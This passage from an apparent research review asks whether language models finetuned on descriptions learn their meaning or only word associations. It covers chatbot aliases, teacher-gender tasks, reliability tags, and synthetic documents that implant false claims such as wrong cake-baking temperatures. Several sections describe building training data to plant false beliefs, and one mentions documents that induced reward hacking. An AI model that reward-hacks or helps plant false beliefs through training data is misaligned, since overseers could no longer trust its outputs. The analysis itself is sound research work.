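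Over 20 training runs, the average effect was 0.58 nats (the unit of log-odds under natural logarithms), with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.36. If a model initially says "Sure" 1% of the time, the odds are 1 to 99, or 0.0101. An increase of 0.58 nats multiplies them by e^0.58, about 1.79, which gives odds of 0.0180 and a probability of about 1.8%. The paper mistakenly equates the effect with a move from 1% to 3%, which would take about 1.1 nats. Even the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.94 nats, would raise the probability to only 2.5%. From a starting probability of 50%, 0.58 nats would raise it to 64%, so the change in probability depends heavily on the starting point.

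Meinke and Evans also added true descriptions of the items that did appear in demonstrations, to give the model evidence that such statements predict the assistant's behavior. The effect was then 0.42 nats, again ±0.36, too close to the first result to tell whether the addition mattered. In both cases the descriptions had a detectable influence, but the model still refused nearly every medical question.

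### Teachers and the weather

Meinke and Evans's other main task allowed them to compare models of different sizes. Given the prompt "Teacher from [country]:", the model had to write a short profile that began with "Male" or "Female". In 300 demonstrations, 80% of teachers from European countries were male and 80% of those from African countries were female, or the other way round. Six further countries, two each from Europe, Africa and Asia, appeared only in descriptions. In these descriptions, one country from each continent had almost entirely female teachers and the other had almost entirely male teachers. For every choice of six countries, they also trained models with all the descriptions reversed and the demonstrations unchanged.

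Using the same country in both directions makes the effect easier to interpret, because the log-odds of the demonstration-only model cancel. The average effect is then half the gap between the two reversed models, and it does not depend on what a model would have guessed about teachers in Italy.

The table gives the average effects in nats, first with descriptions of the six countries alone, then with true descriptions of demonstrated countries added. For scale, it also shows what each effect would do to a described gender that started at 20%.

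| Model | Effect, six countries only | 20% becomes | Effect, true descriptions added | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 0.4 billion parameters | 0.31 | 25% | 0.61 | 32% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 0.18 | 23% | 0.56 | 30% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 0.36 | 26% | 0.50 | 29% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 0.52 | 30% | 0.64 | 32% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 1.46 | 52% | 1.61 | 56% |
| Llama-2, 13 billion | 0.99 | 40% | 1.12 | 43% |

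Every effect is positive, but all are well short of the 3.6 nats needed to go from 20% to 90%, roughly the level the descriptions called for. The demonstrations still had more influence in most cases. Meinke and Evans had expected larger models to rely more on descriptions, but found only weak signs of this. The largest GPT-3 model has over 400 times as many parameters as the smallest, yet its effect is less than twice as large, and the effect is larger in the smaller Llama-2 model than in the bigger one. Differences between the two families are hard to interpret because the researchers trained GPT-3 through OpenAI's finetuning service and Llama-2 on their own hardware, with different settings.

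Meinke and Evans also had GPT-3 write weather reports. The demonstrations became steadily rainier, or steadily sunnier, from January to October, and the descriptions stated that one of the two remaining months was sunny and the other rainy. The descriptions had an effect of 0.34 nats (±0.17), enough to move a probability of rain from 20% to 26%. But when the demonstrations alternated between sunny and rainy years, descriptions of particular years had no measurable effect (−0.01 ± 0.22 over four runs). Meinke and Evans found this surprising and offered no explanation. The model had learned the alternation well enough to continue it into years outside its training data, so perhaps the pattern overrode the descriptions.

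### How far the reversal goes

The teacher task shows how much the wording of the reversed sentences matters. A language model asked to describe a country with male teachers will use "male" and "men" often, and these words alone could make "Male" more likely, regardless of what the sentences claim. Meinke and Evans therefore had GPT-4 write half of the descriptions to say that almost all teachers in the country are men, and half to say that almost none are women. They produced the opposite set by swapping the gender words in each sentence, so both sets mention men and women about equally often next to the country's name. If a model learned only which words occur near "Italy", the two sets should have had about the same effect on it, and the direction-adjusted effect should have been close to zero.

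The reversed arms provide considerably stronger evidence than removal does. A removal experiment such as Experiment 3 rules out the prior guess but not word association. The reversed arms also rule out the prior guess, and they cancel any general shift and count against the simplest form of word association.

Word association could still explain some of the effect, because the balance is only approximate. Some denials may also name the majority, as in "hardly any men, nearly all women", which would add words for the described gender. The model might also learn more from affirmations than from denials. If an affirmation strengthens the link between "Italy" and "female" by 3 units and a denial strengthens the link between "Italy" and "male" by only 2, the model will lean towards "Female" without having understood either sentence. The effects are a few tenths of a nat, so even a small imbalance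 could matter. Meinke and Evans acknowledged that their balancing accounted for the problem only "somewhat". They also ran versions that kept shared words out of the descriptions or the prompts, and the effects were mostly smaller but still positive. Training on the denials alone would be a sharper test, because word association would then produce an effect in the wrong direction.

The task was also easier than Pangolin's in one respect. "Male" and "Female" both occur throughout the demonstrations, so the descriptions only had to change how often the model produced each one for a given country. Meinke and Evans note that they did not test whether a description could produce behavior that was absent from the demonstrations. Experiment 3 did test this, since no demonstration contained German, but it had no reversed arm. Neither experiment shows that a model will start doing something new because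 of a description's meaning rather than the words in it.

The later paper *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, comes closer to that. They trained models on documents that discuss, but do not demonstrate, the tendency of Anthropic's model Claude to exploit flaws in its reward (reward hacking). Such documents could make the behavior more or less frequent. If merely mentioning reward hacking caused the change, every set of documents on the subject should change the behavior in the same direction. Hu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. Changes in both directions are evidence of a learned concept only if they follow what the documents claim and the documents' vocabulary is otherwise comparable.

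## Aliases and the removal of shared words

Besides reversing a description, which changes the claim but keeps the words, researchers can test for word association by keeping the claim and removing the description's words from the prompt. If a description says that Pangolin replies in German, and the prompt contains neither "Pangolin" nor "German", a direct link between those two words can't produce a German reply. The model needs another way to connect the prompt to the description. Researchers either train it on documents that give Pangolin an alias or rely on something it already knows, such as that Rome is in Italy.

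### Naming the company instead of the chatbot

In Experiment 1c, Berglund and colleagues kept the training data of Experiment 1b, including the 300 rewordings of "Pangolin answers in German". For each chatbot, they added 200 documents linking its name to two aliases. Pangolin's documents state, for example, that Latent released it and that it has a 64k context window, but never mention German. The test prompt puts a question about the weather to "the AI assistant with a 64k context window" or to Latent's assistant. The prompt does not include the name Pangolin, which connects the two sets of documents.

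The training data also included 50 demonstrations for each of three auxiliary chatbots under their aliases, showing how to connect an alias to the chatbot's name and behavior. In one demonstration, Reshape's memory-efficient assistant writes that it must be Barracuda and that Barracuda responds in French, then answers "Bien".

The best model, LLaMA-13B, averaged 9% over the seven chatbots. A model would get the same average if it succeeded 63% of the time as one chatbot and always failed as the other six. Scores were close to zero on almost every task except answering in German. GPT-3 models answered in German on most of Pangolin's test questions, but only with a short prompt format that gives the input and then the alias followed by a colon. With that format, they scored zero on the other six tasks. Inviting the models to write out their reasoning gave no clear advantage.

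### Other explanations for the German replies

Berglund and colleagues argue that GPT-3's success at German "cannot be explained without out-of-context reasoning". The design rules out verbatim recall and a direct link from "Pangolin" to "German". GPT-3 is also unlikely to have guessed German from prior knowledge, since nothing about Latent or a long context window suggests that language.

A general shift towards German is harder to exclude. The researchers had ChatGPT reword the descriptions but required it to keep certain phrases, including "AI assistant" and "German". The alias prompts also contain "AI assistant", so they may share words with the descriptions, although not words that single out Pangolin. If GPT-3 had become more likely to speak German as any AI assistant when prompted in the short format, it would pass Pangolin's test and do badly on the other six, which is the pattern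 the researchers found. Counting German replies under Aardvark's alias would be a simple check, but Berglund and colleagues don't report that number.

A chain of associations from "Latent" to "Pangolin" to "German" could explain the German replies, even if they were specific to Pangolin's aliases. Behavior produced this way would not be concept-mediated, but it might count as out-of-context reasoning, depending on how much understanding that term requires.

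A researcher could test whether a model only chains words together by mentioning two chatbots in every linking document, as in "Latent released Pangolin after abandoning its plans for Aardvark", so that both names appear beside "Latent" equally often. Such a model would tend towards both German and calling codes, whereas one that used the meaning would act as Pangolin. Experiment 1c did not include this control.

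One result fits poorly with a chain, however. If the chain runs through "Pangolin", it should work at least as well when the prompt supplies that name. But GPT-3's score for German rounded to zero with the standard prompt in Experiment 1b, which included the name. The prompt formats differ, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the format had more to do with the German replies than the alias did.

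### Removing one shared word at a time

In Meinke and Evans's task about teachers, a model writes a profile that begins with "Male" or "Female". In the original version, a description such as "The vast majority of teachers in Italy are men" shares the country's name with the prompt and may share a gender word with the answer. Meinke and Evans removed such shared words in four ways.

The researchers first took the models they had already trained on countries and prompted them with capital cities, as in "Teacher from Rome:". They then trained new models on descriptions that mentioned only a country's largest cities, choosing one of the top four or five at random for each sentence, and prompted these models with the country. In another version, they replaced "male" and "female" in the descriptions with words such as "man" and "women". Finally, they rearranged the demonstrations so that each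 profile gave the teacher's name before the gender, which means a model has to choose a name such as "Maria" before it reaches the word "Female".

The table shows the direction-adjusted effect in nats for two models and how much of the original effect remained after each change. The results are from the versions without true descriptions of demonstrated countries. An asterisk marks an average over four training runs instead of eight.

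| Version | Llama-2 7B | Share remaining | GPT-3 175B | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.46 | 100% | 0.52 | 100% |
| Prompt names the capital city | 0.35 | 24% | 0.31 | 60% |
| Descriptions name only cities | 0.45* | 31% | 0.22 | 42% |
| Descriptions use "man" and "woman" | 1.06* | 73% | 0.35 | 67% |
| Profile gives the name before the gender | 0.87* | 60% | not run | not run |

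All of these effects are positive. If the models had only matched identical words, every version should have reduced the effect to about zero. Meinke and Evans conclude that matching keywords can't explain the influence of the descriptions. They are probably right about matches between identical words.

The shares are much less certain than the percentages make them look. Meinke and Evans describe nearly all of the effects across the six models as statistically significant at the 5% level, but they give no confidence intervals for the individual versions. For GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, removing the country from the descriptions increased the effect from 0.18 to 0.24 nats, which is hard to explain except as noise. In an appendix, they report that the original version gave an average of 0.69 nats (±0.24) over four runs of the largest GPT-3 model, compared with 0.52 over eight. If those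 four runs were among the eight, the other four averaged 0.35, the same as for descriptions with "man" and "woman". Changing the gender words may therefore not have reduced the effect in the largest GPT-3 model at all.

The large drop for capital cities in Llama-2 7B is more informative. If almost all teachers in Italy are women, it is safe to infer that most teachers in Rome are too. A model that used the meaning of the description might be expected to keep most of the effect, but Llama-2 7B lost about three quarters of it. One explanation is that much of the original effect depended on the country's name. Another is that the models had never seen a profile prompt with a city in it, so their training on teachers may have carried over less well. Inferring the gender of a country's teachers from that of teachers in its largest cities is less certain, as Meinke and Evans acknowledge, so some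 reduction in that test would be reasonable even for a careful human reader.

Replacing "female" with "woman" does not rule out word matching. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and words that occur in similar contexts, such as "woman" and "female", tend to get similar embeddings. Training that makes "woman" more likely after "Italy" could therefore also make "Female" more likely, without the model having used what the sentence claims. The balanced wording of the descriptions is still better protection, because it should roughly cancel links to related words too.

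In the GPT-3 family, the effect of descriptions with "man" and "woman" rises with model size, from 0.02 nats in the smallest model to 0.13, 0.29 and 0.35. The smallest model's effect was 0.31 in the original version, so removing the exact gender words eliminated nearly all of it. This fits the evidence from influence functions that small models depend more on shared strings. But when the training data also included true descriptions of demonstrated countries, the smallest model had an effect of 0.31 even without the exact gender words, so the trend may not be robust.

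The version that puts the name first makes a direct link to "Male" or "Female" least plausible, because the gender is in effect set by the teacher's name the model writes. It is also the least precisely measured, because Meinke and Evans had to sample 1,000 profiles for each country and extract the gender from the text. They discarded samples in which the models recited a description instead of writing a profile, which left more than 90%. For some countries every usable profile had the same gender, which would make the log-odds infinite, so they capped the probability at 99.9%.

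That cap corresponds to log-odds of 6.9 nats, so one country can strongly affect the average. If a country moves from 80% to the cap, its log-odds rise by 5.5 nats, which adds 0.46 nats to an average over 12 countries. This is more than half of the reported effect of 0.87. Meinke and Evans describe a single training run with 12 countries in their text but list four runs in their table, so it is unclear how many countries the average covers.

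None of the reported tests removes both kinds of shared word at once. The descriptions used for the capital-city test still contained "male" and "female", and the descriptions with "man" and "woman" still named the country in the prompt. Training on "almost all teachers in Milan are women" and testing with "Teacher from Italy:" would remove both and come closer to Experiment 1c.

### Known and invented aliases

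The city tests worked better than the chatbot aliases, perhaps partly because the model learned the connections differently. It read about Rome and Italy together in many different contexts during pretraining. It learned from 200 finetuning documents that Latent made Pangolin, in the same short round of training in which it learned Pangolin's description. Other differences could also matter. The teacher task requires only a small change in the balance between two familiar words, whereas the Pangolin task requires a whole reply in another language.

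A known alias such as Rome is more realistic, because real-world facts are usually connected to much else the model has learned, but it gives the researcher less control. "Rome" and "Italy" probably have similar internal representations before finetuning, so a change in what follows "Italy" may partly carry over to "Rome" without any separate inference. The balanced directions limit this problem, because a shift shared by every European place would cancel. A positive effect for capitals therefore means that the change was at least somewhat specific to the right country.

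If researchers invent an alias, they write every document that contains it and can check that it never appears alongside the behavior. The model also has no earlier associations with the alias, unless its words suggest something. An invented alias therefore makes a success easier to interpret, but it also makes failure more likely, because the model must learn two new facts and combine them.

### When a model can't combine two facts

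A model may score low on an alias test even if it learned the description's meaning. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers finetuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on invented facts, then asked questions that required combining two of them. All four models learned the individual facts perfectly and answered the combined questions well when they could write out the intermediate steps. Without written steps, both their accuracy and the probability they assigned to correct answers were no better than chance, so they were not narrowly missing the right answer.

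A model might have learned that Latent released Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German, yet reply in English to a question addressed to Latent's assistant. A researcher can check for this by testing each fact separately and then letting the model write out its reasoning. If the model succeeds at both, the facts are available to it and the difficulty probably lies in combining them. But the test with written reasoning can't replace the original test, because it turns the task into ordinary instruction-following.

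The order of words in the linking documents can also cause a failure. Berglund and colleagues found that a model finetuned on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" does not predict his name after "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called". A model trained only on sentences in which "Pangolin" comes before "Latent" might be unable to produce "Pangolin" when given "Latent", even if it can do the reverse.

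These failures also weaken the chained association objection. If models could follow two separately learned links in sequence as easily as the objection assumes, the four models in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* should have beaten chance. Because much newer models failed at this, GPT-3 is less likely to have chained "Latent" to "Pangolin" to "German" in 2023, but it is also less likely to have combined the facts by their meaning. A general shift towards German, which doesn't require combining anything, becomes a more serious possibility.

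### Arbitrary pairings also transfer

Even when a model goes beyond the facts it was given, it may not be using their meaning. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same learning mechanism produces both sensible and baseless inferences. For example, a model trained on sentences saying that Alice lives in Paris, that Alice speaks French and that Raul lives in Paris may reasonably infer that Raul speaks French. If the second sentence instead says that Alice codes in Java, the model may infer in the same way that Raul codes in Java, although living in Paris has nothing to do with Java.

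Huang and colleagues tested this on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They invented 100 people and divided them into five groups of 20. Everyone in a group shared two facts, such as a city and a language. The training data included the first fact for all 20 people but the second for only four, and the researchers tested the models on the second fact for the other 16. In one dataset, the cities and languages matched as they do in reality. They shuffled the pairings in another, so that people in Paris might speak Mandarin. Three more datasets used pairings with no natural connection, such as a country of birth and a programming language.

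The researchers ranked ten candidate answers by the probability the model gave them and recorded the position of the right one, counting from 0. Random ordering would put the right answer at position 4.5 on average. If the model ranked the five languages above the other candidates, but in random order, the right language would average position 2.

| Model | City and real language | City and shuffled language | Country and programming language | Profession and disliked color | Sport and music |
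|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

In 17 of the 20 results for arbitrary pairings, the average rank was better than 2, so the models had usually learned something about the specific pairing. The exceptions are Qwen-2-7B on shuffled languages and programming languages, and Mistral on shuffled languages. Some of the other results are only slightly better than 2. They may also be inflated, because Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates for each model and pairing and reported the best test result.

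The models did best on real languages, which Huang and colleagues attribute to knowledge from pretraining. A model that knows Raul lives in Paris could guess that he speaks French without seeing any examples of what other Parisians speak. Such guesses may explain some of the success on real languages, but they can't explain success on the arbitrary pairings. The researchers also tested real people's names from a question-answering dataset, randomly pairing ten birthplaces with ten sports. The average ranks ranged from 0.68 to 3.30, compared with 4.5 for random guessing among the ten sports, though the result for Llama-3-8B was very noisy.

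To explain why arbitrary pairings transfer so easily, Huang and colleagues analyzed a transformer, the type of network behind these language models, with a single layer. If the network gives equal attention to the person and the relation in a question, its score for an answer is

score(answer) = W(answer, person) + W(answer, relation)

W is a table of weights in which each entry measures how strongly one input favors one answer. The important entry links Raul to Java. The training data don't include the language Raul codes in, so the model can fit the data perfectly whether this entry is zero or positive.

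The result depends on how the network stores W. If it stores W as one matrix, training favors the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries, and the entry stays at zero. Transformers normally store W as the product of two matrices. Training then favors a small nuclear norm, the sum of W's singular values, which tends to be lower when W's rows and columns repeat the same pattern.

Minimizing the sum of squares and minimizing the nuclear norm give different weights in a simplified example with two people and two answers. Alice has a weight of 1 for both Paris and Java, while Raul has a weight of 1 for Paris and an unknown weight x for Java. The sum of squares is 3 + x², which is smallest when x is 0. The nuclear norm is √((x − 1)² + 4) for x up to 1 and 1 + x above that, so it is smallest when x is 1. Minimizing the nuclear norm gives Raul the same weight for Java as Alice because that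 makes their columns identical.

Huang and colleagues confirmed this difference in a small experiment with 80 people in 20 groups of four, where only one person in each group had the further property in the training data. Both versions of the network fitted the training data perfectly, but only the version with two matrices answered correctly about the other people. They also proved that, under certain conditions, its score for the right answer exceeds the score for any wrong answer by at least

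min(√(m_train / m_test), 1)

where m_train is the number of people in a group whose further property appears in training and m_test is the number whose property doesn't. With one and three people, the minimum is 0.58, on a scale where the training answers have a margin of at least 1. The formula contains nothing about whether the two properties are related in reality. The proof covers only a one-layer network with fixed attention, so it offers a possible explanation for the larger models and doesn't establish how they work.

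If the only four Parisians whose programming language you know all use Java, it is fair to guess that Raul, a fifth Parisian, does too. This inference relies on a pattern across people, and it would work equally well if "Paris" and "Java" were meaningless symbols. A model can therefore apply a fact to a new person without using what the words in it mean.

This mechanism can't by itself explain GPT-3's German replies in Experiment 1c, because it requires examples that have both properties, and the training data showed no chatbot answering in German. It is a more serious concern for the teacher task in the versions where Meinke and Evans added true descriptions of demonstrated countries. Those countries had both a description and matching profiles, so a model could learn to associate one kind of sentence with "Female" and apply that association to Italy without understanding the sentences.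 The versions without these added descriptions are better evidence that the model used the descriptions' meaning, because no country in them had both.

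## Descriptions marked as false or unreliable

Labelling a description as false is a strong test of word association for the same reason that adding "never" is. The sentence "It is false that Pangolin answers in German" contains every word of the original description, but a model that uses the sentence's meaning would not answer in German because of it.

Labeling a description as false differs slightly from reversing it to make the opposite claim, as Meinke and Evans did with their teachers. The label only withdraws the original claim and leaves open what Pangolin does instead, so a model that takes the label into account should behave roughly like one that never saw the description. To interpret the result, a researcher needs to compare the model with one that never saw the description and with one trained on the same text without the label.

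Disregarding a claim labeled as false is harder for a model being finetuned than for a human reader, because finetuning trains the model to predict the false claim itself. The model can do that by making the claim more probable everywhere or only in text that carries the label. Both fit the training data equally well, but in the first case the model will also repeat the claim when the label is gone.

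### Documents that open with a warning

Slocum and colleagues report a test of this kind in an appendix to their study of implanted facts. Their standard training used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each to implant a false claim, for example that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They then repeated the training with a warning at the top of every document that the text was synthetic and that someone had put it into the training data to make language models believe something false. A longer version of the warning also summarized the false account and pointed out which parts were wrong. Another version, meant to be conspicuous, called the document a fake from "Makebelievistan".

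The warnings weakened only the claims the researchers classed as egregious, such as the inverse cube law of gravity. They had little or no effect on plausible claims about recent events, or on subtle technical errors such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane. The longer and more conspicuous warnings worked no better. The result was similar when the researchers trained on conversations and put the warning at the start of the user's message or the assistant's reply.

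When Slocum and colleagues asked models whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the warning and recognized the contents as false. Even without a warning, the original Llama model rated the documents on most topics as highly synthetic, but training on them still changed its answers. The researchers suggest that during training, models either don't use their ability to recognize false documents or use it and absorb the claims anyway.

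For plausible claims, this is strong evidence against concept-mediated learning in this setting, because the models' answers did not follow what the documents as a whole conveyed. Surface association predicts this result. But links between neighboring words are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since models trained on the unlabelled documents applied the claims in tasks that looked nothing like the training text. The models trained on labelled documents may have learned what the individual sentences claimed without connecting those claims to the warning above them.

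The warning was also a small part of each document, which went on to assert the claim over hundreds of tokens. A stricter test would deny the claim wherever it appears, as in "cakes do not bake at 450 °F", so that no passage asserts it when read on its own.

The exception for egregious claims is hard to interpret. A model that learned only word associations should ignore the warning whatever the claim, so the weaker effect on egregious claims could mean that the models used the warning to some extent. But acceptance of the egregious claims was already fragile without the warning, while acceptance of the others was close to its maximum on some measures. A warning that slightly reduced acceptance of every claim might have had a visible effect only on the egregious ones.

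### Difficulty with negation in the prompt

A model may also fail a negation test because it handles negation badly in general. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, describes earlier models that tended to complete "A robin is not a" with "bird". Recent models still have this problem. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues found that models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37–71% of cases, for example answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain.

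Yoon and colleagues traced how the models handle negation to particular components. These components suppress the original answer and promote another from the same category, such as "Paris". The researchers reduced the failures with a training objective that requires a larger shift when the model was more confident in its original answer.

This complicates Zhang and colleagues' comparison of prompts with "is" and "is not". If a model assigns about the same probability to the right city after both prompts, it may have learned the fact but mishandled "not" in the test prompt. Slocum and colleagues avoided this problem because their test questions did not depend on interpreting a negation, and they checked separately that the models understood the warnings.

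Models can also fail to discount a source that the prompt describes as worthless. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave a Gemma and a Qwen model multiple-choice questions, along with an option chosen by a predictor of stated reliability. With four options, a predictor that is right 25% of the time provides no information, and one that is right 0% of the time is always wrong, so its option can be eliminated. Both models still moved towards the predictor's option in each case, and they moved further at 1% reliability than at 5%. The failure to discount bad information is therefore not limited to finetuning, although the causes may differ.

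### Pretending and correcting

Slocum and colleagues found one way to stop the models from absorbing the claims. They trained on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend a false account was true. The instruction included the whole account and labelled it as false. When they tested the model without this instruction, it no longer accepted the claims, even the plausible ones. They suggest that training changed the part of the model involved in role-playing and did not affect its ordinary answers.

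Simple word association does not predict this result, because the conversations still contained the claims. But a less interesting explanation than role-play is that the model could probably already predict most of each reply from the false account and the instruction to follow it, both of which were in the prompt, so training had little to change. The longer warning had also summarized the false account without preventing learning, so a summary alone was not enough, and the instruction to use the information may have been necessary too. When the researchers put a similar instruction at the top of ordinary documents, it protected fully only against egregious claims.

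Training on false statements can also be useful if the model learns to rebut them. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) describes finetuning several open-weight models on false claims that were labelled as false and paired with corrections. The models became more truthful and better at rejecting misinformation. Their training text included true statements for them to learn to produce, whereas the documents with warnings went on to assert the falsehood at length. The improvement could come from the corrections, so it doesn't show that the models learned from the label "false".

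### Tags without a meaning

Words such as "false" and "fake" already have associations from pretraining. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) avoided these associations by marking statements with random six-character tags. They tested whether a model could learn during training which tag accompanied useful statements, and then learn more from new statements with that tag.

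The training data consists of facts about 4,000 famous people, with most of the names replaced by random aliases. Each definition contains a tag, an alias and a name. For example, "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" is meant to convey that xyz is Cleopatra. Separate training examples contain questions and answers, such as a question about what xyz did with the answer "Queen". Each person has six questions, which cover gender, date of birth, date of death, region, occupation and nationality.

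In the first stage of training, the researchers finetuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on tagged definitions together with questions and answers. One tag marked definitions that always agreed with the answers, and the other marked definitions that always conflicted with them. For example, if a definition with the second tag said an alias referred to Socrates, the answers about that alias would describe someone else. In the second stage, the researchers trained the model only on definitions, for new aliases and new people.

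| People | Stage | Definition in training | Questions and answers in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | Reliable tag, agrees with the answers | Yes |
| 1,000 | 1 | Unreliable tag, conflicts with the answers | Yes |
| 400 | 1 | None | Yes |
| 400 | 1 | None, real name instead of an alias | Yes |
| 320 | 2 | Reliable tag | No |
| 320 | 2 | Unreliable tag | No |
| 320 | 2 | Tag not seen before | No |
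| 240 | Neither | None | No |

After the second stage, the model answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second, though nobody had designed the training to do this. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 runs, each with new aliases, tags and groups of people. It was larger when the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias.

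Simple word association can't explain the difference. The tags were random strings with no connection to truth or falsehood before finetuning. In the second stage, definitions with either tag put an alias next to a name in the same way, so the link between alias and name should have been equally strong. The test questions contained no tag. The model also predicted both kinds of definition equally well during training, so it hadn't memorized one kind better.

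The design rules out other shallow explanations. A general shift would affect both groups of aliases, since the same model learned both. The 240 people absent from training provide a baseline for how often the model guesses correctly, which was above zero because some questions, such as those about gender, have few possible answers.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how well the tags predicted whether a definition agreed with the answers. When the tags had no predictive value, the model did not distinguish between them and relied on whether each definition agreed with the answers. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model learned more from a definition that was tagged as reliable but conflicted with the answers than from one that was tagged as unreliable but agreed with them.

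The model still partly absorbed the misleading definitions, even though doing so could make its training answers worse. In the first stage, it did slightly worse on aliases with conflicting definitions than on aliases with no definition. The researchers attribute the model absorbing these definitions to the alias and the name appearing close together.

When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a tag that first appeared in the second stage than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this, and the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one when they combined the two stages. Still, the model may have mainly learned to absorb less from definitions with the unreliable tag, rather than more from those with the reliable one.

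A smaller experiment skipped the first stage and used real words, "is" and "is not", as the tags. The model was better at naming the person behind an alias after training on definitions with "is" than on definitions with "is not". On questions about that person's attributes, such as the country where they lived, "is" had no detectable advantage.

### How a tag can affect learning

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose two mechanisms, which could both be at work. One is gradient alignment. If the gradients of the loss for a definition and for a question about the same alias point in similar directions, learning the definition will also improve the answer. They measured this as

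alignment = average of cos(∇L(definition), ∇L(question and answer))

where the average covers every question paired with the definition of the same alias. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers measured it for the second-stage definitions in a model that had been through only the first stage. Alignment was already higher for definitions with the reliable tag, so an update on one of these would do more to improve the answers.

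It is less clear how the first stage produced this difference. Training in small batches tends to favor weights for which the gradients of different examples agree. The effect of the tags shrank as batches grew and practically vanished when a batch contained nearly the whole dataset. But the model's performance also fell on every group of questions, so the researchers could not be sure that losing this tendency was what weakened the effect.

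In the other proposed mechanism, selective retrieval, the model stores definitions with the two tags in different places and learns in the first stage to retrieve only from the useful store. The researchers trained a probe to predict, from the model's activations while it processed a question, which tag an alias's definition had carried. The probe failed with the usual order of tag, alias and name, but succeeded when the alias came before the tag. In the standard experiment, the model therefore probably wasn't retrieving a definition's tag and using it to determine whether the definition was reliable. More likely, the tag had its effect during training, or the model drew on the useful store without representing which store an alias belonged to.

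The researchers also consider whether the model learns that the tags mean something like "this statement is true" and "this statement is false". They find this explanation insightful but incomplete, because nothing in the training examples required the model to apply such meanings to new definitions. Imran and colleagues offer a related interpretation, that the model infers how reliable a source is because that best explains the answers it has seen.

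The effect may not require such a sophisticated inference. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a weak version of it in a small network trained from scratch on definitions that linked symbols to integers, without any ordinary language. They also found it in an image-recognition network that learned labels for grids of handwritten digits, with a pattern of pixels as the tag. Neither network had a prior understanding of truth or sources to draw on.

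The effect also depended on word order. When the tag came after the alias and name, the effect disappeared on direct questions about names and was weaker on the other questions. Someone who understood the tag as "true" could apply it equally well in either position, but the model predicts the name before it reaches a tag at the end, so the tag can't influence that prediction.

Failure with warnings is stronger evidence about a model's understanding than success with tags. A model that understands a warning should not adopt the claim, so one that does has failed to use the warning's meaning. But a model can pass the tag test without understanding the tags if some cues make training change its answers more than others do. What it learns under a reliable tag could still be an association between an alias and a name.

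### Two news sources for the same chatbot

In their Experiment 2, Berglund and colleagues studied reliability by finetuning the largest GPT-3 model on descriptions of 60 chatbots, each described differently by two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews. For 40 chatbots, the training data also included unattributed descriptions that matched one of the two reports. The researchers call these descriptions "demonstrations", although they contain no examples of the task. Berglund and colleagues then asked the model to state the tasks of the remaining 20 chatbots.

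The reliability of TechNews is the share of unattributed descriptions that matched it, and the rest matched BusinessNews. The table gives the average over five finetuning runs.

| Reliability of TechNews | Agreement with TechNews | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 75% | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.07 |

The model strongly favored the more reliable source, even when that source was right only 75% of the time. In that case it agreed with the source, TechNews, in 92% of cases, while a model that reproduced the source's accuracy rate would have agreed in 75%. A model that had only linked each chatbot's name to the tasks mentioned with it should have found both tasks about equally likely.

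Unlike random tags, the source names could have affected the results. "TechNews" sounds like a better authority on chatbots, and it was the more reliable source whenever the two differed in reliability. The 60% agreement at equal reliability may reflect a slight preference for the name, or just chance, since it is only 12 of 20 chatbots. Either way, it is too small to explain the near-perfect agreement in the top two rows.

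But the model did not need a concept of reliability to do this. It could have learned that a description without a source usually repeats what follows "TechNews", then applied that pattern to the other 20 chatbots. The experiment also measured only recall, since the model had to state that a chatbot answers in German rather than answer in German itself. Berglund and colleagues tried requiring the model to act on the more reliable source's description, but those early results were inconclusive. GPT-3 recalled descriptions much better than it followed them in Experiment 1b, so its success at recall here doesn't show that it would act on the more reliable description.

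### Famous names and anonymous documents

Slocum and colleagues found that models accepted false claims to about the same extent whether or not the synthetic documents they were trained on cited credible sources. One version of the documents cited well-known, credible people and institutions, another cited believable fictional ones, and a third had affiliations and other signs of credibility removed. If models learn during pretraining which sources deserve trust, the documents citing respected people and institutions should have been more effective.

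Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced acceptance on some tests. The drop was clearest when the model had to choose between a full true account and a full false one, both written in technical language. Everyday wording may have seemed less authoritative, but it also matched the test less closely and often made the documents more generic. Slocum and colleagues therefore could not tell which of these changes caused the drop.

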